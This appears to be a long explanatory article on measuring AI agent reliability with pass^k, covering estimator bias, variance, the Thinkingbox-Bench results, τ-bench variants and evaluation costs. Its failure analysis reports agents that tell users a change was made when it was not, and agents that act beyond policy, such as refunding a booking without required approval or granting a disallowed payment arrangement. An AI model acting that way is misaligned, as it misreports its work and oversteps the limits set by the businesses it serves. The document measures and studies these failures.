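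The unbiased estimator needs at least k runs per task. When k equals n, the number of runs per task, there is only one group of k runs, so each task scores 1 or 0. The average is then the fraction of tasks on which every observed run succeeded, or the always-passed share. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this share as its direct measure of reliability.

### Why the plug-in estimator is too high

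Take a task with p = 0.5 that an agent runs four times. The true pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The table lists every possible count and what each estimator makes of it:

| Successes in 4 runs | Probability | Unbiased | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 6.25% | 16.6% |

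On average, the plug-in estimate is more than two and a half times the true value. Chance variation in the observed success rate raises the average of its fourth power above p⁴, by Jensen's inequality.

More runs reduce this bias. For the same task and k = 4, the plug-in averages 8.2% with 20 runs and 6.6% with 100. Adding tasks does not reduce it, because the plug-in is too high on average for every task that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A large k makes the bias worse unless the number of runs also grows. With p = 0.9, the true pass^20 is 12.2%, but the plug-in averages 26.2% with 20 runs.

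### How little one task shows

An estimator can be right on average but far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a framework that tests agents on simulated users with different personalities, gives the example of an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. The plug-in estimate is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

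If the agent's true success probability were 80%, the chance of eight successes in eight runs would be 16.8%, so 2.2% would be a poor forecast. With ten runs and k = 8, the unbiased estimate can take only four values: 0% for seven or fewer successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. With an 80% success probability, these values occur 32%, 30%, 27% and 11% of the time, so the estimate averages 16.8%, which is the true value.

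The plug-in is not much better here. It is exact when the agent gets eight successes, but over all possible counts it averages 28.7%, which is twelve points too high. Its standard deviation is 29 points, against 30 for the unbiased estimator. Averaging over a benchmark of 100 such tasks would shrink both standard deviations to about three points but leave the plug-in's bias at twelve. Milletarì and Kundu warn more generally that a smaller standard error need not mean a more accurate estimate, because a standard error measures how much an estimator varies around its own average. The unbiased estimator is therefore the better choice for a benchmark score, even though its values for individual tasks look crude.

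In one experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a customer-support agent checked refund eligibility 16 times for each of several simulated personalities. Success rates ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, and pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. The low and high values correspond to 14 and 15 successes, so the whole difference comes from one run. In general, a single failure in n runs lowers the unbiased estimate of pass^k from 1 to 1 − k/n, because that is the share of k-run groups that leave out the failed run.

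A perfect record can also overstate an agent's reliability. An agent with an 86% success probability has a 5% chance of succeeding in all of 20 runs, so 86% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound after 20 successes in 20 runs. At that success probability, the chance of eight successes in a row is only 30%. The lower bound is 69% after 8 successes in 8 runs and 97% after 100 in 100. Raising it to 99% requires 299 successes without a failure.

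Estimates are similarly uncertain when some runs succeed and others fail. Agarwal and colleagues continued a refund task eight times from the same saved point, and three of the runs succeeded. The 95% interval for the success probability was 14% to 69%.

A Bayesian analysis can express this uncertainty directly. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success probability is before any runs, and updates it with the results. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues find that pass@k ranks models unstably when runs are few, and propose reporting the updated estimate with an interval instead. The same approach works for pass^k. If the prior treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, an agent with 20 successes in 20 runs has a 51% chance of succeeding in all of the next 20. Both of the other estimators give 100%. The 51% depends on the prior,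 and would be higher for an agent known to either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

### The exact variance

Milletarì and Kundu (November 2026) derive an exact formula for how much the unbiased estimate varies on one task. Imagine drawing two groups of k runs at random from the same n runs. If the groups have r runs in common, they contain 2k − r different runs between them, and the chance that all of these succeed is p^(2k−r). Two groups with no runs in common would both succeed with probability p^(2k). The variance is the average difference between these two probabilities, weighted by how often each overlap r occurs:

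variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k,r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n,k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the two sets share exactly r runs, and it is zero when that overlap is impossible. For k = 2, n = 4 and p = 0.5, the two pairs share one run with probability 4/6 and both runs with probability 1/6. The variance is 4/6 × (0.125 − 0.0625) + 1/6 × (0.25 − 0.0625) = 0.073. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.27, which is larger than the true pass^2 of 0.25.

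The formula also shows what additional runs achieve. For a task with p = 0.9, the true pass^8 is 43.0%, and the standard errors are as follows:

| Runs of the task | Standard error, one task | Standard error, average of 100 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 42.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 27.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 11.6 points | 1.2 points |

Eight runs of a task form only one group of eight, so the estimate of pass^8 for that task is either 0 or 1. With 20 runs, two groups of eight typically share about three runs, so they provide partly separate evidence.

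In practice p is unknown, so researchers substitute the observed success rate. If all 20 runs succeed, this makes the estimated standard error zero, even though the true success probability may well be below 100%.

### Few runs and few tasks

The 100 tasks in the table all have the same success probability. When tasks differ, a second source of error appears, because a benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. For the average success rate, Milletarì and Kundu write the total variance as

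(variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / n) / number of tasks

More runs per task shrink only the p(1 − p) part. More tasks shrink both parts.

Their numerical example has 20 tasks with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 runs of each. The average success rate is 48.25%. Treating the 400 runs as independent tests gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, about 2.9 times as large, because repeated runs of a task don't add new tasks to the sample. The limited number of runs contributes only 2.0 points of error, so measuring every task perfectly would lower the total from 7.3 to about 7.1 points.

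The same mistake of treating runs as independent would have caused a larger error on a real benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench. It calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly drew 507 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats and keeping all 20 results of each task together, and recorded how much the score changed. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.7 points either side. Treating its 10,140 runs as independent would have given 0.9 points either side.

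For pass^k, the relevant variance between tasks is that of p^k. Each task's estimate lies between 0 and 1, so if the true average is q, the total standard error cannot exceed √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the number of tasks. For gpt-4o's pass^8 of just under 25% on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, this limit is about four points. A benchmark with 50 tasks can have a standard error of up to seven points, however many runs its developers add.

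Variation between tasks counts as error only if the goal is to predict an agent's performance on similar tasks. To measure performance on exactly these 507 tasks, evaluators can ignore that variation and add runs until the estimate is as precise as necessary. The calculation for predicting performance on similar tasks also assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of them. Developers usually choose tasks deliberately, and extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice.

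Comparing agents is easier, because both can run the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu's Qwen model scored 53.4% on 104 travel-booking tasks before further training and 62.7% after it, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two versions had run separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the 9.3-point gain would have been 4.8 points, and the gain could have been due to chance. Both versions ran the same tasks, so the standard error Milletarì and Kundu report for the gain is only 1.1 points.

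*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares agents task by task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each task, the test subtracts the old agent's number of successes from the new agent's. It drops the tasks where the difference is zero, ranks the rest by the size of the difference, and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain. This detects a consistent improvement even if few tasks reach a perfect record.

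### Two estimators in one column

Thinkingbox presents the unbiased formula but reports the plug-in estimate. Li and colleagues explain that the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, so it hardly distinguishes between models on difficult tasks.

In the revised version of the paper, the main table of repeated-run results gives pass^20 for each model and also the number of tasks that the model passed in all 20 runs. With 20 runs and k = 20, that number divided by 507 is the unbiased estimate, so anyone can compare the two. For six of the models the results are:

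| Model | Tasks passed 20 out of 20 | Share of 507 tasks | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 241 | 47.53% | 47.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 231 | 45.56% | 46.89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 128 | 25.25% | 30.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 13.81% | 15.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68 | 13.41% | 17.60% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0% | 0.72% |

Among the models with a score above zero, the two figures agree only for Claude Opus 5. For the others, the published score is higher, as the plug-in estimate would be. Grok-4.3 has a positive published score even though it failed every task at least once in 20 runs.

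The match for Claude Opus 5 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The model had mixed results on 160 tasks, succeeding in about 12 of 20 runs on average. With the plug-in estimator, a single task with 19 successes would have raised its score by 0.07 points. The plug-in would give 47.53% only if none of these tasks had between 15 and 19 successes. The column therefore appears to use the unbiased estimator for Claude Opus 5 and the plug-in for the rest.

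This affects the paper's headline comparison. The abstract compares Claude Opus 5's 47.53% with Kimi-K3's 17.60%, but Kimi-K3 scores 13.41% when the unbiased estimator is used for both. Claude Opus 5 ranks first either way, since the plug-in could only raise its score. The order changes lower in the ranking. Kimi-K3 is two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the published column, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed two more tasks in all 20 runs. The plug-in gives partial credit for near-perfect records, which favours Kimi-K3 because it had mixed results on 408 tasks, compared with 215 for Claude Opus 4.6. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank either model above the other.

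The stated reason for the plug-in is also weaker than it seems. At k = 20, a task with 10 successes in 20 runs contributes about one millionth of a success, which is no more informative than zero. A task with 15 successes contributes 0.3% of a success, one with 18 contributes 12%, and one with 19 contributes 36%, so nearly all the extra credit comes from tasks that the model almost always passes.

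A smaller k would distinguish the difficult tasks better without introducing bias. From the same 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 19.4% for a task with 15 successes and 1.6% for a task with 10.

### What the runs cost

Repeated runs multiply the number of tokens an evaluation uses. Li and colleagues report each model's average tokens per turn and average turns per run. Multiplying these gives roughly 390,000 tokens per run for Claude Opus 5. The full evaluation of 10,140 runs therefore used about 4 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5, compared with about 1.5 billion with GPT-5.4. The totals are high because each turn includes the accumulated conversation, the tool descriptions and earlier results.

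When the total number of runs is fixed, spreading them over more tasks generally gives a more precise estimate than running each task more times, provided each task still has at least k runs. For example, if 400 runs are used to estimate pass^8 on tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running 20 tasks 20 times each gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, while running 50 tasks eight times each gives 4.4. This comparison leaves out the cost of writing the tasks, which can exceed the cost of the runs.

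If the tasks already exist, the number of runs should depend on the size of the difference the evaluation is meant to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported gains of two to three percentage points may be noise, and recommend using a power analysis to work out the number of runs in advance. Suppose an agent's average score on a fixed benchmark has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between complete rounds, roughly what they found for coding agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, each of two agents would need four rounds for a three-point difference, nine for two points and 36 for one point. These numbers apply to pass^1. Pass^k needs a separate calculation because its variance depends on k and on how the success probabilities are distributed.

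Bjarnason and colleagues also found that papers too rarely report how many runs they used. Without that number, a reader cannot tell how precise a score is. A pass^k score also depends on the estimator used, and if papers published the number of successes for each task, readers could calculate the score with either estimator.

To check whether they have enough runs, Milletarì and Kundu repeatedly draw smaller random subsets from up to 40 runs per task. They recalculate the average success rate and its interval for each subset, then plot both against the number of runs. Once the interval stops narrowing noticeably, further runs of the same tasks add little.

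Evaluators can also save runs by varying the number of runs per task. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a method that keeps running tasks whose results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. A simpler method works for the always-passed share. Evaluators can stop running a task after its first failure, since one failure rules it out. A task with a success probability of 50% would then take about two runs on average instead of 20. However, evaluators could no longer report an ordinary success rate, because every shortened series ends in a failure and dividing successes by runs would therefore give too low a figure on average.

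Researchers are still developing statistical methods for pass^k. According to Milletarì and Kundu, two anonymous manuscripts submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 analyse the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of runs: *Are agent reliability rankings real?* and *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts*. They say that neither manuscript extends this analysis from individual tasks to groups of tasks and whole benchmarks.

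## What twenty runs per task show about current agents

Thinkingbox-Bench tests each of 18 models 20 times on each of its 507 business tasks, showing which tasks a model always completes and which it completes only occasionally. Li and colleagues, from Microsoft and four universities, published it in August 2026 and have since revised the results.

### How Thinkingbox grades a run

The tasks take place at five fictional organisations: an online electronics shop, a hotel booking company, a car insurer, the internal IT desk of an online bank, and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm. Each has about 100 tasks. The researchers started from confidential support cases at real companies and rebuilt them with invented people and records.

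The databases are small, with 72 to 231 rows, but the rules are long. The hotel policy has 3,684 words, and an average hotel task takes about nine actions.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a support ticket is open. To pass, the agent has to add the request to the booking, close the ticket with the correct resolution, and tell the guest that the hotel cannot guarantee a quiet room. The agent fails if it says it has added the request but leaves the booking unchanged.

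The grader compares the final database with the expected one, and any missing, wrong or extra change fails the run. For 30 of the tasks, including this one, a second model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message. For the other 477, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that makes the right change but misreports it to the customer still passes.

Every run of a task starts from the same records and the same opening message. GPT-5.4-mini, at temperature 0.3, writes the simulated user's later messages, and most agents run at temperature 1, so both sides of the conversation vary. The simulated user cooperates and never changes its goal, although it sometimes adds facts of its own. Technical faults such as API errors count as failures, so a single outage can prevent an agent from succeeding in all twenty runs.

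### Two agents with the same average

The table gives results for seven of the models. It shows reliability as the number of tasks passed in all 20 runs, because the paper's pass^20 column appears to mix two estimators.

| Model | pass^1 | pass@20 | Never passed | Mixed results | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 106 | 160 | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 45 | 334 | 128 (25.2%) |
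| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 67 | 358 | 82 (16.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 58 | 347 | 102 (20.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 147 | 129 | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 31 | 408 | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 54 | 415 | 38 (7.5%) |

The averages of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one percentage point, with 95% intervals that extend about four points either side for Astra and three for Kimi-K3. In an evaluation with one run per task, the two agents would probably have looked equal.

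Over 20 runs, Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks, or four out of five. On their mixed tasks, Astra succeeded in 50% of runs and Kimi-K3 in 55%, so the models differ mainly in how many tasks they pass only some of the time.

Astra therefore comes close to passing each task either every time or never. Kimi-K3 is far from that, but its chance of success still varies between tasks. It passed 68 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, while an agent with a 57% chance on every task would almost certainly have passed none of them 20 times in a row.

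A company that could check every result and retry after each failure would eventually complete 476 of the tasks with Kimi-K3 and 360 with Astra. Without such a check, it would complete about the same share of requests with either one, but Astra's failures would be limited to 276 of the tasks, while Kimi-K3's would be spread across 439.

Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed are possible. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it must have passed at least 116 of these 147. Astra may be misreading the same rule in the same way each time, but the published results do not show whether it is. Consistency does not help on tasks where an agent makes the same mistake in every run.

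Counting only the tasks passed in all 20 runs also makes the contrast look somewhat sharper than it is, because a single failure excludes a task. Kimi-K3's published pass^20 of 17.60%, which appears to be a plug-in estimate, implies that it passed at least 56 other tasks in 16 to 19 of the 20 runs.

### How the ranking changes

Claude Opus 5 ranks first of the 18 models by average success and by always-passed tasks, but ninth by pass@20. Astra ranks fifth by average success, second by always-passed tasks and eleventh by pass@20. Kimi-K3 ranks first by pass@20, but sixth by average success and seventh by always-passed tasks. GPT-5.4's rank varies least, from second by average success and pass@20 to third by always-passed tasks.

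Astra passed 231 tasks in every run, the second-highest count. GPT-5.4 came third with 128, although its average is seven points higher than Astra's. In November 2026, Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* added Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 67.16% and passed 241 tasks in every run, the same number as Claude Opus 5.

An earlier pair of models showed a similar contrast. In Microsoft's first results, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 37.91% and Kimi-K2.6 averaged 37.66%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70% of the tasks at least once and 13.8% every time, while Kimi-K2.6 passed 84% at least once and 3.2% every time. The revised paper lowers the average for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.09%, so their averages are no longer nearly equal.

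Results also vary by type of business, so a company choosing an agent for insurance claims would learn little from its overall score. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs in retail but 50% in hotel booking, where GPT-5.4 reached 68%. Kimi-K3 had the best retail score, 82%, but scored only 41% at the bank's IT desk. Across the 14 models in the main comparison, retail was the easiest domain, with an average of 59%, and car insurance was the hardest, with 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures.

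### What the failed runs looked like

In Thinkingbox, it was hard to tell successful runs from failed ones by reading only the conversation. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and asked how many would have looked successful to an observer who could not see the database.

In 84.9% of the failures, the agent closed with a message that asked no question. In 80.9%, it had also called at least one tool that changes data. In 67.2%, both were true and the last tool result contained no explicit error, so these runs would have passed a simple check of the final message and the tool log.

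In 77.6% of the failures, a database field held the wrong value. The agent made an extra change to the database in 43.3% and left out a required change in 25.4%. The categories overlap because one run can contain several errors.

The researchers also sorted the failures by a fixed set of rules, applied in order. The first category covers runs in which a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover. It accounts for 79.9% of failures on average across 14 models. In one example, an employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for permission to edit. The tool returned an error because he already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission and then granted the new one, but it told him it had updated his access, then ended the conversation.

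In another 10.3% of the failures, the agent made a wrong change with no unresolved tool error. In one case, a car-insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. The agent looked up her history and found two payment arrangements in the past year, the maximum for her type of account, but granted a third. The tool accepted the change, so detecting the mistake required knowing the policy.

In 7.0% of the failures the agent gave the user an incomplete answer, and in 2.9% it never made a required change. In one run with a missing change, a customer asked about a ticket for a missing parcel, and the agent correctly told her it was still open. She was satisfied, but the run failed because the policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold. A failed run can therefore be a clerical omission like this one or money sent to the wrong place.

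The order of the rules inflates the first category. A run that contains both an unresolved tool error and a wrong change counts only as a tool failure. Tool errors are also common in runs that succeed. In one, GPT-5.4 looked up a customer's membership and received an error because she did not have one yet. She had written to ask for one, and the agent then created it.

The first category accounted for 97.0% of Astra's failures and 84.8% of Kimi-K3's. Kimi-K3 had a larger share of failures in which it made wrong changes (8.2% against 1.9%) or left the user's request unresolved (6.0% against 0.3%). The analysis counts runs and does not separate tasks that a model always fails from those it fails occasionally, so it cannot show whether Kimi-K3's occasional failures have different causes from Astra's constant ones.

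### Training a model to repeat its successes

The check that grades a run can also serve as a reward for training. Microsoft used it to train Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Before training, the model passed 453 of the 507 tasks at least once but only 38 in every run.

The training method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same task eight times. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The method then makes the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task because no attempt is better or worse than average.

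To avoid wasting attempts, the researchers first ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task. They kept 187 tasks on which its chance of success probably lay between 8% and 90%. None of these came from the benchmark. Training lasted 50 steps, each with 18 groups of eight attempts, and changed the results as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.70% | 60.78% |
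| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |
| Tasks always passed | 38 | 107 |

The number of tasks passed in every run nearly tripled, while the number passed at least once hardly changed. Microsoft interprets this as sharpening, meaning that the model became more likely to use approaches that already worked some of the time and may have lost a few that it rarely used.

In one hotel task, a traveller wanted to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 runs before training, the model changed the booking without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20 runs, but it omitted a required tag in one of them, so the task still does not count as always passed.

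The evidence for greater consistency is fairly strong for this model. Milletarì and Kundu report only a point estimate of the rise in pass^k, but the published counts allow a rough check. Even if the 107 tasks included none of the original 38, the standard error of the change would be about 12 tasks. The increase of 69 is nearly six times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The small fall in pass@20 could easily be due to chance. Milletarì and Kundu found that the 95% intervals for the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 both include zero. In their results by domain, 35 tasks had no success before or after training, so the trained model passed 19 tasks that the original never passed and failed every run of 26 that the original passed at least once. With only 20 runs per task, many of these tasks may have a low chance of success in both versions.

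The choice of training tasks may also explain why the model gained so little new ability. The researchers had removed the tasks it almost always failed, so it had few chances to learn to solve them. A different selection of tasks, or a method that shows the model correct solutions, might have raised pass@20 as well.

The improvement was uneven. Average success rose by 14.5 points at the bank's IT desk but only 3.9 in retail. Across all five domains, the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Milletarì and Kundu judged 164 of the 417 changes statistically significant when they tested each task separately.

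The full result comes from one training run of one model. Li and colleagues label step 50 the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) but don't explain how they chose it. If they used the benchmark to choose, the gain is somewhat overstated. The training tasks came from other kinds of business but shared the benchmark's general design and grading method, and Microsoft has not tested whether the gain carries over to unrelated settings. Two smaller experiments, which trained only a small set of added weights, also raised average success, from 32.94% to 53.17% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 5.65% to 13.33% for Qwen3.5-9B.

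After training, Qwen3.8-27B had a higher average than Astra, 60.78% against 58.31%. It still always passed fewer than half as many tasks.

### What a dependable task costs

Microsoft also compared the models on price. It estimated the cost of all 10,140 runs for each model from the cheapest suitable list prices on 20 September 2026, then divided the total by the number of successful runs and by the number of always-passed tasks:

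| Model | Cost per successful run | Cost per always-passed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.276 | $7.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | $0.139 | $8.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.475 | $13.30 |
| Kimi-K3 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | $0.177 | $24.36 |

Kimi-K3 costs less than Astra per successful run, but nearly three times as much per task passed in every run. Training Qwen3.8-27B cut its cost per successful run by about a fifth and its cost per task passed in every run by two thirds. These figures exclude the cost of the training, which used 24 high-end GPUs.

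The second column divides the cost of the whole evaluation, including failed runs, by the number of tasks the agent passed in every run, so it is not what a company would pay to have a request handled. The average run cost about $0.17 with Astra and $0.14 with Kimi-K3, and a company that already knew which tasks were dependable would pay roughly that much each time. The figure also rises with the number of runs. Using 40 runs per task instead of 20 would double the total cost, while the number of tasks passed in every run could only stay the same or fall.

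Neither column includes the cost of failures. An agent that wrongly refunds a hotel booking can lose far more money than the difference in cost between any two models in the table.

### How coding agents compare

The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on software bugs were also less consistent than their stable overall scores suggested. Those scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points between complete rounds of the benchmark.

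Total scores on Thinkingbox would be similarly stable from one round to the next. The published counts imply that the standard deviation of the score for a single round through the 507 tasks is at most about 1.2 points for Astra and 2 points for Kimi-K3, even though Kimi-K3 passed some runs and failed others on four fifths of the tasks.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that k runs of the same task include both successes and failures. At k = 5, the gap was 37.4 points for the coding agent DeepSWE-preview and 27.1 points for Devstral-2 in the scaffold where it did best. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but their detailed results show that this figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.

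Astra's gap on Thinkingbox was 25.4 points at k = 20. The gap never shrinks as k increases, so it would be no larger than that at k = 5, which means Astra was more consistent on these business tasks than either coding agent was on software bugs. Kimi-K3's gap was 80.5 points at k = 20, but this can't be compared directly with the coding study because no agent there had more than ten runs per task.

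The coding results also show how much consistency can depend on the scaffold. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the bugs in an average run with the researchers' own minimal scaffold, but only 34.9% with the more elaborate R2E-Gym. At temperature 0, its average in R2E-Gym was 35.4%, and its pass@5 was 60.3%. The model could evidently repair many of the bugs in R2E-Gym too, but needed several attempts.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs repeatable, and it could also make an agent worse. With the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, a small early difference between runs can decide the outcome. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework, and the first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then searched a single file and inserted the method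 in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole folder, found the correct place and solved the task.

Models are much more consistent on short programming problems. Li and colleagues ran eight of the Thinkingbox models five times on each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, in which a model completes a single Python function. GPT-5.4 averaged 93.9% and solved 88.4% of the problems in all five attempts. Astra averaged 94.8% and solved 94.5% in all five. Astra wrote identical programs across all five attempts on at most 16 problems, so its correct solutions usually varied between attempts.

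GPT-5.6-sol was almost as consistent as Astra on these problems. Its average success rate was 93.3%, and it solved 92.7% of the problems in every run. On Thinkingbox, it passed some runs and failed others on 358 of the 507 tasks, nearly three times as many as Astra.

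## Other benchmarks that require success in every run

Thinkingbox runs every task 20 times, while most other benchmarks that have adopted pass^k run each task three or four times. They also differ in what counts as a successful run and in what changes between runs.

### Technical support with a customer who has to help

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything, and the simulated customer just talks. In technical support, the customer may also have to do things, such as restart a phone or turn off its airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone. The agent can look up the account and switch on services such as roaming, but it has to talk the customer through any steps on the phone itself.

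A program builds the telecom tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, a function that repairs it and a test of the result. For example, one function switches on airplane mode, another switches it off, and the test checks that the phone has service. Combining faults from 15 groups gives 2,285 possible tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. A run succeeds if all the tests pass at the end, regardless of how the conversation went.

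Barres and colleagues ran each task four times and plotted pass^k for k from 1 to 4. They set the temperature to 0 to make the output as repeatable as possible, whereas the original τ-bench ran its simulated user at temperature 1. An agent therefore faces different amounts of variation in the two benchmarks, even at the same k.

GPT-4.1 averaged 74% in retail, 56% in the airline domain and 34% in telecom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 49% in telecom, about the same as in the airline domain, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom, so more of its failures there were on tasks it sometimes completed. The same comparison is harder to interpret for GPT-4.1 because its airline and telecom averages are 22 points apart.

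Much of the difficulty in telecom comes from having to work through a customer. When the agent controlled the phone itself, with no customer involved, pass^1 rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Barres and colleagues report only pass^1 for this experiment, so it is unclear whether working through a customer made the agents less consistent or made some tasks impossible for them.

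The τ²-bench paper also defines pass^k loosely in its summary of earlier work, as the fraction of k runs that succeed. Under that definition, an agent that succeeded in three of four runs would score 75%, but its pass^4 is zero. The average score would also be the same for every k, so the paper's curves, which fall as k increases, must use the usual definition.

### Banking tasks in τ³-bench

Sierra released the next version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It corrects the three older domains and adds a test of voice agents and a new domain called τ-Banking. The agent's instructions contain all the rules in the older domains, but in τ-Banking the agent first has to find the rules in 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures.

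*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average task draws on about 19 of these documents and needs nine or ten tool calls. The documents also name 51 tools that the agent cannot use until it finds them there. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so an agent fails if it handles the requests in the order she makes them. As in τ-bench, the final state of the database determines whether a run succeeds.

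Shi and colleagues tested agents on 97 tasks and report pass^1 to pass^4. With four runs per task, these four scores are enough to work out how many tasks an agent passed zero, one, two, three or four times. Pass^4 gives the number of tasks with four successes, pass^3 then gives the number with three, and so on down. The results are whole numbers of tasks, as they should be if the scores come from four runs and the unbiased estimator. In the table, the first four columns are from Shi and colleagues and the last three follow from them:

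| Agent and how it found documents | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | Never passed | Mixed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, command line | 25.52% | 16.84% | 11.86% | 9.28% | 59 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, search by meaning | 24.74% | 17.01% | 14.43% | 13.40% | 57 | 27 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, command line | 24.74% | 14.95% | 11.34% | 9.28% | 53 | 35 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, documents supplied | 39.69% | 31.62% | 28.35% | 26.80% | 43 | 28 | 26 |

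The middle two agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each succeeded in 96 of 388 runs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run of 13 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in every run of nine, which Shi and colleagues present as a difference in reliability. With so few tasks, chance could easily produce a gap of four, and their significance tests cover average success and the share of required actions completed, but not pass^4. GPT-5.2 also dropped from 13 tasks to nine when it searched the documents from the command line.

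For the last row, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 exactly the documents it needed. The number of tasks it passed in every run rose from nine to 26, but it still failed 43 tasks in all four runs, so finding the right documents was only part of the problem.

GPT-5.2 was less consistent when its instructions contained the whole document collection. It averaged 11.86% and its pass^2 was 2.23%, so after one success on a task it had about a 19% chance of succeeding again, compared with 66% when it searched from the command line.

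Sierra's *τ-knowledge* updated the results in May 2026. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%, or 20 of the 97 tasks. Sierra describes this pass^4 as more than double the 9.3% at launch, but that figure belongs to the agent that had the best pass^1. The best pass^4 at launch was 13.4%. Unlike the agents at launch, the newer models could choose freely among keyword search, search by meaning and the command line, so some of the improvement may come from the better search options.

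### Office work and a pass threshold

CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, was an early use of pass^k outside customer service. One agent scored 22.22% on single runs but 8.89% when it had to succeed in all three runs (k = 3). If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its score would have fallen to 1.1%, so even this early agent was fairly dependable on a few of the papers.

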